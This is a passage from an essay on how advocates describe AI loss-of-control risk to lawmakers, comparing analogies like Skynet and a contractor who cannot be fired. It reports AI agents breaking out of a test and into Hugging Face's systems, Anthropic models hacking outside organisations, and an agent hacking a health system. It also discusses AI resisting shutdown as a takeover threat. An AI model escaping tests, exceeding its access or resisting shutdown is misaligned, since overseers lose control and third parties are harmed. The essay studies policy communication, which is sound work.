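The zoo illustrates the argument's two premises well. People are more powerful than tigers and don't share their goals, and the tigers ended up in cages although nobody hated them. The comparison is less helpful on how people might lose control of AI, because tigers didn't design human beings or get to test them first. A sceptic could reasonably say that this difference is decisive. Beall had the same problem when he told the House committee that superintelligent systems might be as far above people as people are above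 snails.

Sanders told the panel's audience that the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes". A train is a good image for something people can't stop, but it has no goals and doesn't try to keep anyone from braking. It also follows rails, whereas Sanders went on to complain that the builders don't know where the technology is heading.

Fortune (2026) compared British lawmakers to a frog that doesn't realise it is boiling until it is too late. The image suits a gradual loss of control, but real frogs tend to jump out as the water gets warmer. An official who knows this can dismiss the comparison as easily as one to a film about time travel. False details are therefore a problem for most comparisons, not only those to films, though films have more of them and theirs are more vivid.

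García Martínez prefers to compare AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that they are safe before the public uses them. A listener who opposes the same requirement for AI has to argue that those standards are too strict or that AI is a different sort of product. The comparison is unlikely to make anyone laugh, and it is useful for arguing that governments should regulate AI, but it doesn't explain why a machine might resist control. She also warns that a short meeting can easily turn into a discussion of bridges.

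The Future of Life Institute was used to seeing a Terminator in every article about its work, and it tried to replace the film with other fiction. Scientific American describes two contests the institute supported, one for teams who imagine worlds with friendly AI and one for television scripts. The winning script was set in a town where AI serves everyone equally, until a murder upsets the residents. Javorsky says that people can't steer towards good futures they haven't imagined. That may be true, and over many years such stories could change what people picture when they think of AI. But a witness who answered a question about Skynet by describing a pleasant town would seem to be avoiding the question.

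### What people who brief lawmakers report

Private meetings have no transcripts, so the main evidence about them comes from the advocates who attended. These advocates have an interest in showing that their work succeeds.

García Martínez advises against opening with the claim that AI could cause human extinction, because the listener will ask how and she will have to prove it to someone who doesn't know her. She begins instead with a 2023 statement in which scientists and the heads of AI companies said that reducing this risk should be a global priority. She lets the parliamentarian read the names and then asks what could be worrying these people, so the conversation starts from a document rather than a film. Some parliamentarians object that chief executives exaggerate the power of AI to attract investors. She replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees risked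 losing millions of dollars in equity.

Films are not among the main challenges she describes. She more often met people who thought AI was too weak to worry about, such as a staffer who told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". One parliamentarian trusted company boards to stop anything dangerous. She jokes that a robot doing a backflip gives people a better sense of what is coming than a polished pitch. If she is right, advocates who avoid all robot imagery may be giving up a useful way to show people what is coming.

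Her experience is a reason, though not a strong one, to doubt that Skynet is the main obstacle in private meetings, at least in Britain. It is weak evidence because she says parliamentarians are too polite to tell her when they think something is stupid, and those who already thought so may never have agreed to meet her.

Some advice about wording turned out to be wrong. In a later post for ControlAI, García Martínez recalls showing the group's campaign statement to several members of parliament and staffers, who all told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the statement. Advocates therefore have some reason to doubt insiders who tell them what politicians will never say. But this doesn't show that the word helped, since a milder statement might have attracted more support.

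She also thinks politicians have to be able to explain a position in their own words to constituents and colleagues. This is a problem for anyone who accepts the Skynet comparison, because politicians will easily remember it but may not want to repeat it to a reporter.

García Martínez's later post also quotes an American advocate who uses the name Mass_Driver. In December 2024, Mass_Driver met with at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. In February 2025, he met a representative who didn't know that people can't simply look inside a large language model to see how it works. Another office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is. A careful explanation of how Skynet differs from the real argument is of little use to officials who are still learning these things.

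### Real incidents as examples

By the autumn of 2026, speakers who wanted an alternative to the films could cite real events. Blackburn began her September article with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could soon escape human control. She then pointed to the July break-in at Hugging Face and three Anthropic models that had hacked outside organisations.

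Sceptics can dismiss a film as fiction, but to dismiss events like these they have to explain why a break-in doesn't matter. They may have a good explanation, since people were still able to stop the agents.

A speaker can exaggerate a real event too. Blackburn wrote that "Not a single human was involved" in the July attack, although people had built the agents and set up the test. Her article also moves on quickly to child safety, copyright and electricity bills, and the bills she promotes by name mostly address those problems rather than loss of control.

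Sanders relied on both events and experts in his speech of 2 December. Yeni Şafak reports that he cited the British prime minister on a sharp rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks and the Australian prime minister on an OpenAI agent that had hacked the country's health system. Only the Australian case is much like loss of control, because criminals who use AI to attack a company presumably get what they want from it. Sanders had no event to cite for human extinction, so he had to ask his audience to trust experts. He said that he was not an expert but listened to experts, and he quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying that he and others earnestly believe AI could kill everyone.

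Opponents found other ways to undermine that trust. According to Hindustan Times, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated his resignation with nonprofits that fund liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to resign was his own. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports President Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". These opponents could discredit Coxon by suggesting that he was working for the other party, without having to dismiss his warning as science fiction. Cruz doubted Coxon but shared his fear, telling a television audience that week that AI was "scary stuff".

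### Why the timing can't show which wording worked

Congress paid far more attention to loss of control in September 2026 than it had a year earlier, and advocates had better real examples to offer by then. Much else changed at the same time, so the added attention doesn't show that the examples succeeded where the films had failed. A *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times describes Coxon's resignation, letters to OpenAI about the break-in, approaching elections, heavy lobbying and preparations for talks with China, all within a few weeks. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told the newspaper that most politicians were hearing directly from a researcher for the first time. If he is right, who was speaking may have mattered more than which examples they used.

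The break-in also changed how warnings sounded, whatever their wording. In June 2026, a senator told that AI might escape its developers had to imagine it, but by September he could remember reading about something similar. A speaker who got a better reception in September might have got it even with her old speech, including its mention of Skynet.

Some lawmakers were already worried. Newsday covered a House roundtable in April 2026 at which Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether people "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank where Omaar works, said he didn't think AI was going to kill us, and then urged the government to fund safety research. The only science-fiction reference Newsday reported from the meeting was a compliment from Eric Burlison of Missouri, who said one company's automated factories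 were the closest thing to *Star Trek* he had ever seen.

ControlAI's campaign in Britain shows how much results can change while the wording stays the same. García Martínez says the first ten or so supporters were by far the hardest to get. Support then grew steadily to 40 or 50, and much faster after that, as supporters introduced their colleagues and constituents wrote to their representatives. The statement contained the word "extinction" throughout. If the group had removed the word halfway through, support would still have accelerated, and the group might well have credited the new wording. García Martínez also credits outside causes, such as the spread of deepfakes.

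The group's figures don't measure persuasion well either. In May 2025 García Martínez reported that one in three of the lawmakers she had met backed the campaign. Andrea, in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, later counted more than 110 supporters and more than 200 parliamentarians briefed. The implied rate of more than half isn't comparable with the earlier one in three, because some politicians signed without a meeting, as *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* points out. Neither rate covers politicians who never answered an invitation.

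ControlAI's work led to action in Parliament. In March 2026, a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, to a cybersecurity bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had written to prevent the development of superintelligence, although bills of this kind very rarely become law. This is good evidence that persistent advocates can get politicians to act. But none of these advocates describes varying their wording at random between meetings in the same few weeks, which they would have to do to find out whether it mattered.

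### "Are we building Skynet?"

Suppose that a senator puts this question to a researcher in late 2026. The four answers below are all invented. In the first, she refuses the comparison:

> No, Senator. I'm concerned that a very capable system could pursue the wrong goal and stop us from switching it off. The movie is about robots that hate people, and nobody serious is worried about that.

The expert is wrong about the film. Nobody in it says that Skynet hates people, and the real danger she describes is close to the plot. Her answer is also confusing. In a hearing, the opening "No" protects her from the worst headline, but it gives her opponents a clip of an expert saying there is nothing to worry about. A senator who remembers the film well can tell her that she has just described it, and people will laugh at her. In a private briefing she risks little ridicule, though a staffer may wonder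 why she said no.

She could acknowledge the film and turn to evidence:

> I know it sounds like the movie. But in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of the test and broke into another company's computers. People stopped them. I'm worried about future systems that we can't stop, and I'd like independent experts to test for that.

This answer is accurate, because she says that people stopped the agents and that the rest is a worry about the future. It describes clearly what happened but doesn't explain why a system would resist being stopped. It is probably the hardest of the four to ridicule in a hearing, because the senator would be joking about a real break-in. He might still notice that she hasn't said yes or no, and ask again. In a briefing, the staffer has time to ask how a break-in could lead to a permanent loss of control, so the researcher needs to have the full argument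 ready.

Another option is to accept the comparison with corrections:

> It is like Skynet in one way. In the movie, the military puts a computer in charge of its weapons and then can't switch it off. I do worry that we'll hand over control and not get it back. My worry doesn't involve time travel, robots or a computer becoming self-aware, and I can't tell you how likely it is that we'll lose control.

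Of the four answers, this one is the most direct, and it is accurate about both the film and the argument. The senator probably understands it at once. It is also the riskiest answer in a hearing, because an editor can cut the clip after the first sentence and report that an expert told the Senate it was building Skynet. She could reduce the risk by describing the similarity first and never saying "yes". This may be the best answer in a private briefing, where nobody is filming, though the staffer might still shorten it to three words when passing it on to the senator.

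Finally, she could replace the film with a comparison from ordinary life:

> Imagine a company that lets one contractor run its computers, payroll and door locks. He's good at it, so nobody else learns how. When the company tries to fire him, it can't get into the building.

The contractor story is a fair picture of how people could come to depend on a system and then be unable to remove it. It is less accurate about what might follow, because the company can call the police, and nobody could do that if an AI system had gained control of a whole country. Anyone who has managed an office will understand the story, but they may take the danger for an expensive nuisance. The story offers very little to laugh at in either a hearing or a briefing. In a hearing, though, a senator who asked about Skynet may feel that the speaker dodged the question by telling a story about a locksmith. In a briefing,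 the staffer can ask the speaker what the contractor has to do with AI.
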